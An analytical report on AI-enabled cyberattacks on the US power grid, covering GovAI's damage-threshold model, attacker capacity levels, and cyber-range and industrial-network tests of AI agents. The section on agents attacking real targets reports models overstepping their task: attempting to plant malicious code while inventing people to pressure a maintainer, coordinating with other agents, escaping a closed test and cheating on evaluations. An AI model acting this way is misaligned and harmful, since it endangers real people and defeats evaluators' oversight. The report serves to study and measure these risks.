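The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization, has estimated how large an attack on the US power grid would have to be to cause a disaster. Warnings about laboratory intrusions rarely include such an estimate. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that causes $100 billion of economic damage. The threat model is compound because the attackers start in computer networks and do their damage through a long blackout. GovAI concludes that the scenario is a poor basis for deciding when AI developers should add costly safeguards specifically against grid attacks.

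### From damage to blackout

GovAI works backwards from the harm, whereas many threat models start with an attacker's capabilities. It starts with $100 billion in damage, estimates how large a blackout would cause that much, and then considers what an attacker would need to cause one that large. It estimates that around 100 million people, nearly a third of the US population, would have to lose power for roughly a week.

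Starting from a damage figure makes the analyst work out how large the attack would have to be. People often skip that step when they start from the Ukrainian power cuts and imagine the same thing on a larger scale. The drawback is that the whole analysis depends on the starting figure. GovAI's figure matches one that OpenAI uses. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), another GovAI report, states that OpenAI tracks AI capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage.

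The estimate works out to about $143 per person per day without power. An independent figure is similar. The security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group put the cost of an outage at nearly $39 million a day for 100,000 customers, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. That is nearly $390 per customer, or about $156 per person if each customer account serves two and a half people.

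### Is it really 10,000 times larger?

GovAI says such a blackout would be roughly 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. For comparison, the 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. If all of them lost power for six hours, which is probably an overestimate, the total was 56,250 customer-days without power. A hundred million people without power for seven days would lose 700 million person-days, about 12,400 times as much.

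A customer is an account, not a person, and one account may serve a whole family or a factory. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) blurs this difference by saying that the attack left over 200,000 people without power. At two and a half people per account, the Ukrainian attack caused about 141,000 person-days without power, and the ratio falls to 5,000. If the average outage was three hours, the ratio goes back up to 10,000, and GovAI's claim holds under either assumption.

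An event in January 2026 could change the result more. US Cyber Command reportedly switched power off and on in Venezuela during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. An article from Georgia Tech attributes the blackout in Caracas to manipulated control systems rather than bombed power lines. If this attack had cut power to two million people for 12 hours, the loss would have been a million person-days, and the gap would shrink to less than three orders of magnitude. These numbers are only illustrative, but one such attack on a large city would be enough to make GovAI's comparison out of date.

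Other recent cases were far less severe. In December 2025, Poland stopped an attack on two heat and power plants that could have cut off heating for nearly 500,000 people, according to ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Michael Ball, the head of E-ISAC, said that same month that no loss of electricity had been linked to a cyberattack, presumably referring to North America.

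A blackout 10,000 times larger may be less than 10,000 times harder to cause, because failures on a power grid can spread without further help from an attacker. In August 2003, an accidental blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. But most of them had power again within two days, so the blackout was much shorter than the one in GovAI's scenario.

### Why GovAI finds no single bottleneck

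GovAI examines two pathways. In one, attackers physically damage critical grid equipment. In the other, they trigger a cascading blackout, in which each failure causes more, and they keep the power from coming back. GovAI found no single narrow technical obstacle in either pathway. It thinks the main constraint is operational capacity, the ability to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

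A single leak or AI breakthrough would probably help attackers of infrastructure less than it would help the makers of computer worms, which spread from machine to machine on their own. Halstead and Righetti argue that one ingredient of a worm is much harder to get than the rest: code that can take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked code of this kind that the NSA had developed, and within two months other attackers had used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging worms ever. Attacks on infrastructure, Halstead and Righetti write, need "a much broader suite of capabilities".

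The threat model uses a scale of operational capacity from RAND, an American research organization, to compare attackers. The numbers of attackers in the last column come from a small survey and are rough.

| Level | Staff and time | Budget for one operation | Examples | Attackers whose limit is this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | About 1 million |
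| 2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 people in various professions, a year | Up to $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10 to 50 |
| 5 | 1,000 people with exceptional expertise, several years | Up to $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

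The levels differ in more than budget and staff. States at the upper levels also have legal cover, spies and the ability to intercept communications, none of which an AI model can provide.

Much smaller grid attacks may also need a state. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which about a million American customers lose power and direct losses run to billions of dollars. It assigns this attack to level 4 and supposes that the attackers limit the damage to avoid an unequivocal military response. The level is an assumption of the scenario, so it cannot confirm GovAI's finding, but it shows that another team of modellers also had a large organization in mind.

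### What this means for testing AI models

A narrow bottleneck gives developers a specific question to test by experiment. For worms, Halstead and Righetti ask whether AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the necessary code in three months of full-time work. They estimate that if it did, the expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Developers can use that estimate to decide how much the test result matters.

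If GovAI is right, no equivalent test exists for the grid. An AI model might be excellent at finding software flaws, but its user could still lack the people to manage a hundred intrusions and keep them hidden. A test of that constraint would have to measure how many staff AI can replace in a long operation that requires several kinds of expertise. A high score on a short hacking exercise would be weak evidence of this ability.

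GovAI's case against using the $100 billion scenario as a trigger also depends on who the attacker is. AI that let low-skilled attackers carry out an attack this complicated would probably create worse dangers in other fields first. The most capable states may already be able to carry it out, and outside an active conflict, fear of retaliation or escalation seems to hold them back. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

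This reasoning is least convincing for states with moderate capacity, such as Iran. AI could make more difference to them than to the leading powers, which can already do more without it. Iran has also been at war with the United States in 2026, and the threat of retaliation deters a government less when it is already under attack.

### An earlier model on LessWrong

*Electric Grid Cyberattack* (Tomes, 2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong, analysed a $100 billion grid attack before GovAI did. Tomes chose $100 billion because it was ten times the estimated damage from NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack so far. The post came out of a two-week research sprint, and Tomes called its conclusions tentative.

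Tomes examined whether a published attack scenario would do the damage claimed for it. In the scenario, from a 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, attackers damage 50 generators and black out much of the eastern United States. Lloyd's supposed that restoring 90 percent of the power could take three weeks. Tomes thought that reserves and undamaged plants could do it in about a day, and that causing a long enough blackout would require damaging roughly eight times as many generators. Tomes also considered a method that would need fewer targets and judged it more feasible, but still immensely difficult and highly speculative.

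Tomes put the probability of a $100 billion attack at 0.1 to 1 percent a year and called this an informed subjective guess. According to Fortune (2015), Lloyd's used one in 200, which is in the same range. But insurers commonly have to be able to survive a one-in-200-year loss, so Lloyd's may have chosen this figure as a benchmark rather than a forecast.

In both models, such an attack would be extremely hard, mainly because it involves so many systems. Tomes described the attack first, then asked how far AI could help with its steps, and concluded that in 2024 it could not help enough to matter. GovAI instead asked which constraint AI would have to relax, a more useful question for someone designing a test.

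Their agreement is also weaker evidence because the two did not work separately. Tomes thanked Luca Righetti, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, and Matthew van der Merwe of GovAI for their help. Righetti joined GovAI in early 2025 and started its threat modelling team, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

### How reliable is the damage estimate?

Lloyd's estimated much higher damages than GovAI for a similar number of people. In its scenario, 93 million people lose power at a cost of $243 billion, and the most extreme version costs over $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal. Part of the difference comes from how long the power stays off, and part comes from what Lloyd's counted. In the version Tomes examined, businesses and households lose $130 billion directly, but the total is $544 billion when the wider effects on the economy over five years are included.

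Whether wider losses count greatly affects how large a blackout would have to be to cause $100 billion in losses. If they count and are about three times as large as direct losses, a blackout roughly a quarter the size of GovAI's would be enough. On the same assumptions about people per account and length of outage, that would still be more than a thousand times larger than the Ukrainian attack. But it might require fewer targets, so the case that operational capacity is the main constraint would be somewhat weaker.

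There are also reasons to think the damage would be lower. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) uses hurricanes to judge what long blackouts do to a society, and doubts the common prediction of riots and looting. Hurricanes are an imperfect guide, because repair crews know what caused the damage and can come from regions that still have power. If a cyberattack cut power to 100 million people, fewer neighbouring regions could help, and engineers might not know whether the attackers were still in the network.

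### Recovery

Both models depend heavily on how fast engineers can restore power. In Ukraine, they did so within hours by switching equipment back on by hand. Automatic protection also disconnects equipment before it breaks, so most of a grid can be intact after a blackout. In a 2007 US government test, engineers destroyed a generator through its controls, but they had turned off its protective equipment beforehand. The test shows that such damage is possible, but not that an outsider could cause it at a working power station, let alone at many.

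Caution can lengthen an outage even when little is broken. In 2021 the operator of Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, shut it down for six days after a ransomware attack on its office computers, although the attackers had not touched the industrial equipment. Grid operators who suspected sabotage might also hesitate to switch everything back on. But they would be under far more pressure to restore service than a fuel company, because hospitals and waterworks depend on the grid. Neither model is based on much evidence about how people would behave in a national blackout.

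Changes in the grid may make recovery easier. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US research laboratory, argues that solar panels, batteries and local control systems greatly increase the number of targets an attacker would have to disrupt. That supports GovAI's view that capacity is the constraint, unless the new equipment all depends on a few shared control services.

### Which threshold should developers use?

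GovAI suggests that attacks causing $10 billion in damage would be qualitatively easier and might make a better threshold. If damage grows in proportion to the blackout, that means 10 million people without power for a week, or 100 million for about 17 hours. The shorter blackout wouldn't require the attacker to keep the power off for days, which may be one reason GovAI considers attacks on this scale easier. Either blackout would still be about 500 times the size of the Ukrainian attack in person-hours without power, assuming two and a half people per account and six-hour outages in Ukraine.

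There is no agreed dollar threshold for a catastrophe. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses $1 billion, according to Halstead and Righetti. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses $20 billion a year. One participant objected that cyberattacks involving AI already cost more than that worldwide. An annual total of many small frauds is very different from a single blackout that causes the same dollar losses.

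Multiplying the damage from a $100 billion grid attack by Tomes's guess at its probability gives an expected cost of $100 million to $1 billion a year. Righetti estimates that certain AI advances in biology could raise the expected harm from epidemics started by lone attackers by 12,000 deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. Both estimates are very uncertain, but the gap between them is large enough to support GovAI's claim that AI capable of helping unskilled attackers would probably be more dangerous in other fields.

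A purely economic threshold also leaves out deaths. A power cut can affect far more hospital equipment than ransomware does, so an attack could cause well under $10 billion in economic damage and still kill people.

### Can AI supply the missing capacity?

AI has improved a great deal since Tomes wrote. OpenAI's o1-preview, which Tomes cited, solved 2.5 percent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Halstead and Righetti write that AI became dramatically better in 2026 at turning software flaws into working attacks. The experts in their survey had expected AI to reach the worm threshold in 2031, and the professional forecasters had expected 2029, but Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late.

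If GovAI is right about the constraint, this progress matters more for worms than for the grid. AI that can run many intrusions at once would challenge its argument more directly. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 already had dozens of targets, though few of the intrusions succeeded and none involved industrial equipment.

Attackers can also reach many targets without a large organization if the targets are alike. Tomes pointed out that breaking into 50 similar systems takes much less than 50 times the effort of breaking into one, and the attacks on more than 100 American water systems in July 2026 are consistent with this. But those attackers did not need to disrupt the systems at the same time, whereas a grid attack on the scale GovAI describes would require disrupting many targets at once.

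Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably best equipped to carry one out (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). This is compatible with GovAI's conclusion, since a serious attack could still do far less than $100 billion of damage.

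## Tests of AI agents on industrial networks

GovAI's argument about the power grid depends on how many skilled people AI could replace in a long attack. The most direct evidence comes from tests in which a model attacks a simulated network without human help. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models before and after their release, has published results from a series of these tests, and the models' performance improved greatly during 2026. Most of this testing was on office networks, but one of the institute's simulated networks includes operational technology (OT). Three other tests made public in the autumn dealt more directly with industrial systems.

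### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The AI Security Institute first tested seven language models on two cyber ranges it designed, and none finished either one, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of the institute's publications. The range called The Last Ones simulates a company's office network. A complete attack has 32 steps, from the first look at the network to full control of it, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Cooling Tower is an industrial range with seven steps, and the attacker has to get through both ordinary IT and OT.

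In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than the average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's higher average came mostly from the three attempts it finished.

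Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT part, which was enough to protect the simulated plant. The test therefore did not measure how well it could attack the industrial part, and the institute warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking OT.

In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. The new checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

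Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The Cooling Tower result still showed that a model could complete an attack on a range with an industrial part. The institute did not report where the seven failed attempts ended, so it is unclear whether IT or OT was the main difficulty for the newer checkpoint.

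How much a low success rate would hold back a real attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. On cyber ranges, a failure only uses up computing time, but in a working plant it can set off an alarm or stop the process, as the Triton group did by accident in June 2017.

### Single tasks and complete attacks

The institute also gives models shorter capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find a weakness in one system and use it to retrieve hidden data. Until April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level tasks. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time, but it finished The Last Ones in 30 percent of attempts and Cooling Tower in none.

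In May, Mythos Preview still did better on single tasks than on the ranges. It succeeded every time at the six longest single tasks, each of which would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. The newer checkpoint still failed 4 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones and 7 of 10 at Cooling Tower, even though the institute set a much higher limit on the ranges for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit was 100 million tokens on the ranges and 2.5 million on each of these single tasks.

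Complete attacks are harder than single tasks because the model must succeed at every step. Suppose that the steps of The Last Ones were independent and the model had one chance at each. With a 73 percent chance of success at every step, it would complete all 32 about once in 24,000 attempts. To finish three times in ten, it would need about a 96 percent chance at each step. The real steps must therefore be easier on average than an expert-level task, or the model can recover from its mistakes, and probably both. A single-task score therefore does not directly predict how often a model will complete a whole attack.

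The institute's best-known estimate of the pace of progress comes from the single tasks. It is based on the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

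These estimates have become less reliable as the models have improved. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more, so the institute can no longer tell at what length the best models would begin to fail. The human times for nearly two-thirds of the tasks are experts' estimates rather than measurements. The tasks cover general security skills such as finding flaws in websites. The institute has too few ranges to calculate a similar trend for complete attacks, let alone industrial ones.

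### Zero Energy

By the end of the year the institute needed a harder range. The new one, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The models had to gain administrative control of the research section without being told how.

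Despite its name, Zero Energy appears to contain no OT. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes it as an IT network, and the institute calls it an enterprise network in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The results are still relevant to industrial attacks, because an intruder often has to cross an office network to reach a plant's controls. In April, Mythos Preview failed to get past that part of Cooling Tower.

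The institute announced on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate has a lower bound of about 74 percent.

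Of the two models that solved the range, the newer one needed much less time and money. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while for GPT-6 Astra it took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared that time with the five months people had spent on the range. Thesis9 points out that people spent those months building the network, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have taken.

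The institute had expected Zero Energy to last longer. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the new tests that "the models blew through them the first time we tested," according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The most important change from the earlier ranges is that nobody had planted a way into Zero Energy, so the models had no guaranteed route. This is closer to the position of someone attacking a real company. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a weakness, so a model that kept looking was sure to find something. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

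But the models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. The institute had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to limit help with hacking, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. Automated security software protected the network, but no people or AI systems watched for or responded to intruders. One built-in protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent updates. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services.

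A mistake in the range's setup also helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended, although they still had no login credentials. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do once they have a foothold than of how well they can break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version of the range.

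The models also faced disadvantages. They had no internet access, and a small network without real users offers fewer ways in because there is nobody to deceive. The institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better setup, a larger budget or a human directing the model could all improve them.

The cost is relevant to GovAI's claim that attackers of the grid would run out of staff before they ran out of technical means. On RAND's scale, which GovAI uses, a lone hobbyist has $1,000 for an operation, and the median run on Zero Energy cost about a sixth of that. A hundred runs would cost less than $17,000. To attack a hundred real companies, the attackers would also have to avoid being noticed by staff, keep their access, and coordinate what happened next. The Zero Energy runs did not test any of this, but they suggest that the computer work in each intrusion is becoming a small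 part of the cost.

OpenAI's safeguards would matter less if similar models became freely available, because anyone can download an open-weight model and try to remove its restrictions. In summer 2026, the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stays the same, an open-weight model with the abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November, would appear between about March and June 2027.

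### What the ranges include

The three ranges differ in ways that affect how much their results reveal about an attack on a plant.

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | IT | IT and OT | IT |
| Steps | 32 | 7 | No fixed route |
| Way in planted by the designers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Starting point | Access to the network | Access to the network | More internal access than intended, but no login credentials |
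| Automated defences | None | None | Yes |
| People responding to the attack | None | None | None |
| Developer's safeguards | Not reported | Not reported | Off |
| Real industrial equipment | None | None reported | None |
| Simulated process physics | None | None reported | None |
| Best result in these tests | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower is the only one of the three ranges with an industrial part. The institute has disclosed little about that part in its announcements, which do not describe the simulated equipment or state whether the range calculates how a physical process would respond to the attacker's actions. If a range leaves out a real plant's physical delays and protective devices, a model can complete it without doing anything that would damage a real plant.

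The lack of defenders in a test also matters more when the target is a plant than when it is an office. The first two ranges did not penalize agents for setting off alarms, so the agents had no reason to be careful. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, points out that even a failed attack on an industrial system could interrupt an essential service. A careless agent might therefore be easier to catch, and more likely to cause an accidental shutdown, than its results on a range suggest.

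### Booz Allen's laboratory

Booz Allen, a consultancy and large US government contractor, tested AI agents on physical equipment in an isolated OT laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective across eight scenarios. The agents navigated industrial systems that were new to them, adapted when something blocked them, and moved equipment within minutes. Starting from a compromise at the edge of the network, they reached the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

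Booz Allen's laboratory test is the most direct evidence so far that AI agents can get from computers to physical machinery, because equipment moved during the test. The models on Cooling Tower may have had only simulated controls. The Booz Allen test also suggests that unfamiliar equipment is less of an obstacle to current models than it was to the intruders in Ukraine, who took months to prepare the 2015 power cuts.

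However, Booz Allen's time of 16 minutes can't fairly be compared with those months, because the intruders who took months had to stay hidden inside working companies. Zero Energy is a better comparison. Its median run took more than 50 times as long as the agents in Booz Allen's laboratory needed to reach the control network. The models and objectives differed, but such a large gap suggests that the route in Booz Allen's laboratory was much shorter or much less well protected.

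The headline figures also omit the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate. The agents may have met every objective in the eight scenarios on the first attempt each time, or only after many failures. The result would be more impressive if the agents had no hints from people and had to get past defences typical of a real plant. It also depends on the objectives, since moving a valve to any position is easier than keeping it in a harmful one while operators try to correct it.

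### Frenos's comparison of ten models

Frenos, whose chief executive thinks AI has already removed most of the need for expertise, tested how well models can plan industrial attacks. Its researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to reach particular objectives. Sabin reports that they ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to construct a complete plan.

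Three of the models that the researchers classed as frontier succeeded in roughly 90 percent of their attempts, while three others in that group succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2 percent of its attempts, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2 percent.

With about 250 attempts each, the difference between 90 and 32 percent is far too large to be chance, although the difference between 32 and 36 percent could be. The large gap is strange because the models supposedly had similar ability. Some developers' safeguards may have stopped their models from helping. If so, the low scores are poor evidence of what those models could do, because an attacker might be able to get around the safeguards. Alternatively, Frenos's setup may have suited some models better than others. Harry Thomas, its chief technology officer, described the setup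 as relatively simple and thought that a better one could have helped the models.

Outsiders cannot settle this because Frenos did not name the models. They cannot repeat the test on the same models, see whether a newer version does better, or compare the results with the institute's. The meaning of a score also depends on how the researchers decided that a plan had succeeded. A score of 90 percent would mean much more if experts judged whether each plan would work at a real plant than if a program only checked whether it matched an expected answer.

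Frenos sells security testing for industrial systems and Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services to governments and companies, so both gain customers when people worry about attacks on infrastructure. This is a reason to want more detail from them, though it doesn't mean their results are wrong. The AI Security Institute, which does not sell protection, found similarly rapid progress on office networks.

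### Claude and industrial controllers

Cybersecurity Dive reported on September 1 that a third test showed Claude could help hackers develop attack strategies against the programmable logic controllers that water utilities and other industries use (Jones, 2026, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*). Two weeks earlier, five US agencies had warned that attackers were already using AI to write code for industrial controllers.

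In this finding, Claude's role is that of an adviser or toolmaker, and a person still directs the attack. The finding supports the agencies' warning that AI reduces the expertise an attacker needs, but "could help" covers everything from explaining a manual to solving a problem that would have defeated the attacker. Only an uplift study, with a comparison group that had the manuals and a search engine, could show where in that range Claude's help falls. A strategy for attacking a controller also does not provide knowledge of how the plant it controls works.

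### From a plan to an injury

The Frenos and Claude tests mainly measured planning. A good plan can still fail if the description of the target is out of date, a password has changed, or an operator is using a machine that was supposed to be idle. Frenos also gave its models information about their targets, which spared them the reconnaissance that took up much of the attackers' time in the Ukrainian and Saudi cases. A model that can plan an attack when given this information may be unable to gather it.

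On the other hand, an agent may not need a good plan. The models on Zero Energy found their routes by trial and error. A model that scored poorly in Frenos's comparison might do better if it could act on the network and see the results. Planning scores are therefore an unreliable guide to what an agent could carry out, and could overstate or understate it.

Moving equipment is also far from causing harm, since valves open and pumps start all day in a normal plant. To hurt someone, an attacker usually has to make the process dangerous and keep it that way despite the operators and the safety system. Booz Allen's result shows that an agent could move equipment, but no published result shows that one could do the rest.

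Researchers could test some of this without endangering anyone. An agent could attack one of Idaho National Laboratory's working models of industrial systems while trained operators tried to keep the model running. The researchers would record whether the protective equipment stopped the process in time and whether the agent had understood what its commands would do. Running the test enough times to get a reliable success rate would be expensive, and the researchers would need strict precautions to keep the agent away from real plants.

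### Agents that attacked real targets

An incident in July 2026 showed why such precautions are needed. The AI Security Institute was comparing an older cyber range with a new one, in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, they found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken 19 unauthorized actions in total against real people and organizations.

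Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. The other five models never did so in their 44 combined runs. These are small numbers from one badly configured test, so they are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere.

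In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, but the volunteer refused the code. One agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. However, it said that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that only human vigilance had stopped them.

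The institute had given the agents the access they misused, whereas the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a closed test. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within its limits. The error cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, since some went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

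The institute could not say whether the agents had identified their targets as real. OpenAI has reported several incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber tests run by outside organizations, including the institute. In every incident, the models had weaker safeguards than usual.

None of the actions the institute described involved industrial equipment, but the same behaviour would be more dangerous in an industrial test. An agent that cannot find a way into a simulated waterworks might look for a real one with similar controllers, and the July attacks showed that many such controllers are exposed to the internet. Real equipment can also break, or people can lose their supply, before anyone can end the test.

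### The pause and the new precautions

The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming those tests. By October 1 it had made all three and could restart most of its testing, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The first change was to make staff justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. The second was monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. In July the institute had learned of the attack only because its general security system detected the traffic. The third was to redesign the tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task. Staff now limit in advance what the model could reach and check that the task can be solved by the intended route. The institute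 described these changes as the first phase of a longer effort.

In November the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range without internet access. The results may understate what the model could do, because a real attacker could download tools and look up information. The restriction was still sensible, because the institute had reported in September that GPT-6 Astra, the other model to solve the range, attempted unauthorized attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

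Isolation also makes some results more trustworthy, because cutting off the internet removes some of the shortcuts a model could use to cheat. A model that takes a shortcut outside the intended task can look more skilled than it is, and the institute announced in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Isolation does not stop an agent from exploiting mistakes in the range itself, such as the one that gave the models extra access on Zero Energy.

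Agents may also notice that a network is artificial. In an experiment the institute described in April, an agent in a closed test environment worked out the name of the organization, the likely identity of one of its operators and some of its recent research. An agent that suspects a test might be bolder or more restrained than it would be against a real company.

A closed laboratory with real machinery avoids part of the trade-off in industrial tests, because the equipment can be realistic even without internet access. But it cannot easily reproduce the remote connections that contractors set up for many customers, which the FBI thought had helped the July attacks on water systems to spread. A test that included those connections would need simulated contractors, suppliers and customers as well as pumps, and none of the tests published in 2026 seems to have had them.

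## Studies of people using AI to plan or carry out attacks

Cyber ranges measure what an AI agent can do alone, but many attackers would work with a model. Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people by having them play the attacker with or without it. In studies from 2025 and 2026, AI helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but much less clearly with laboratory work or a complete cyberattack. The cyberattack result was out of date within months because AI agents could by then do the same tasks almost unaided.

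### How researchers design these studies

Researchers can't recruit real terrorists, so they use students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints are different. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCTs are randomized controlled trials), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found that this was a common concern. Researchers can at least specify how skilled the stand-ins should be. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) mostly chose people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Experience with AI matters too. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thought that someone who had never used a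 chatbot would gain little from one, but might do much better after six months' practice.

Randomized trials assign people by chance to work with or without AI, so that the two groups are similar on average. The control group can usually use the internet but not AI, which is hard to arrange now that search engines show AI-generated answers. In the largest public laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools on the study's laptops and network, but 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted using AI occasionally.

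People may also refuse to work without AI. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, quotes a February 2026 finding by METR, which tests AI models, that 30 to 50 percent of the software developers it surveyed had held back some tasks from a study because they did not want to do them without AI. If the remaining tasks are those where AI helps least, the study will underestimate uplift. The post proposes comparing people who use new models with people who use the previous ones. That would show what each new model adds, but many small improvements could add up to a large one that no single study detects.

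Written plans need expert judges because, unlike hacking challenges, they have no definite answer. Ideally, the judges don't know which plans had AI help. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which judges scored each plan separately for biology and operations. The two scores were combined using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. One plan scored 1.25 for biology and 4.5 for operations, giving a combined score of 2.37, whereas the ordinary average would have been 2.88. The lower score reflects how good logistics cannot make up for wrong science. Similarly, success at one stage of a compound attack cannot make up for failure at another.

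Uplift has no agreed definition. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over another. Gupta and colleagues set a stricter test, counting uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to improve a plan they already had.

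### RAND's two cyber studies

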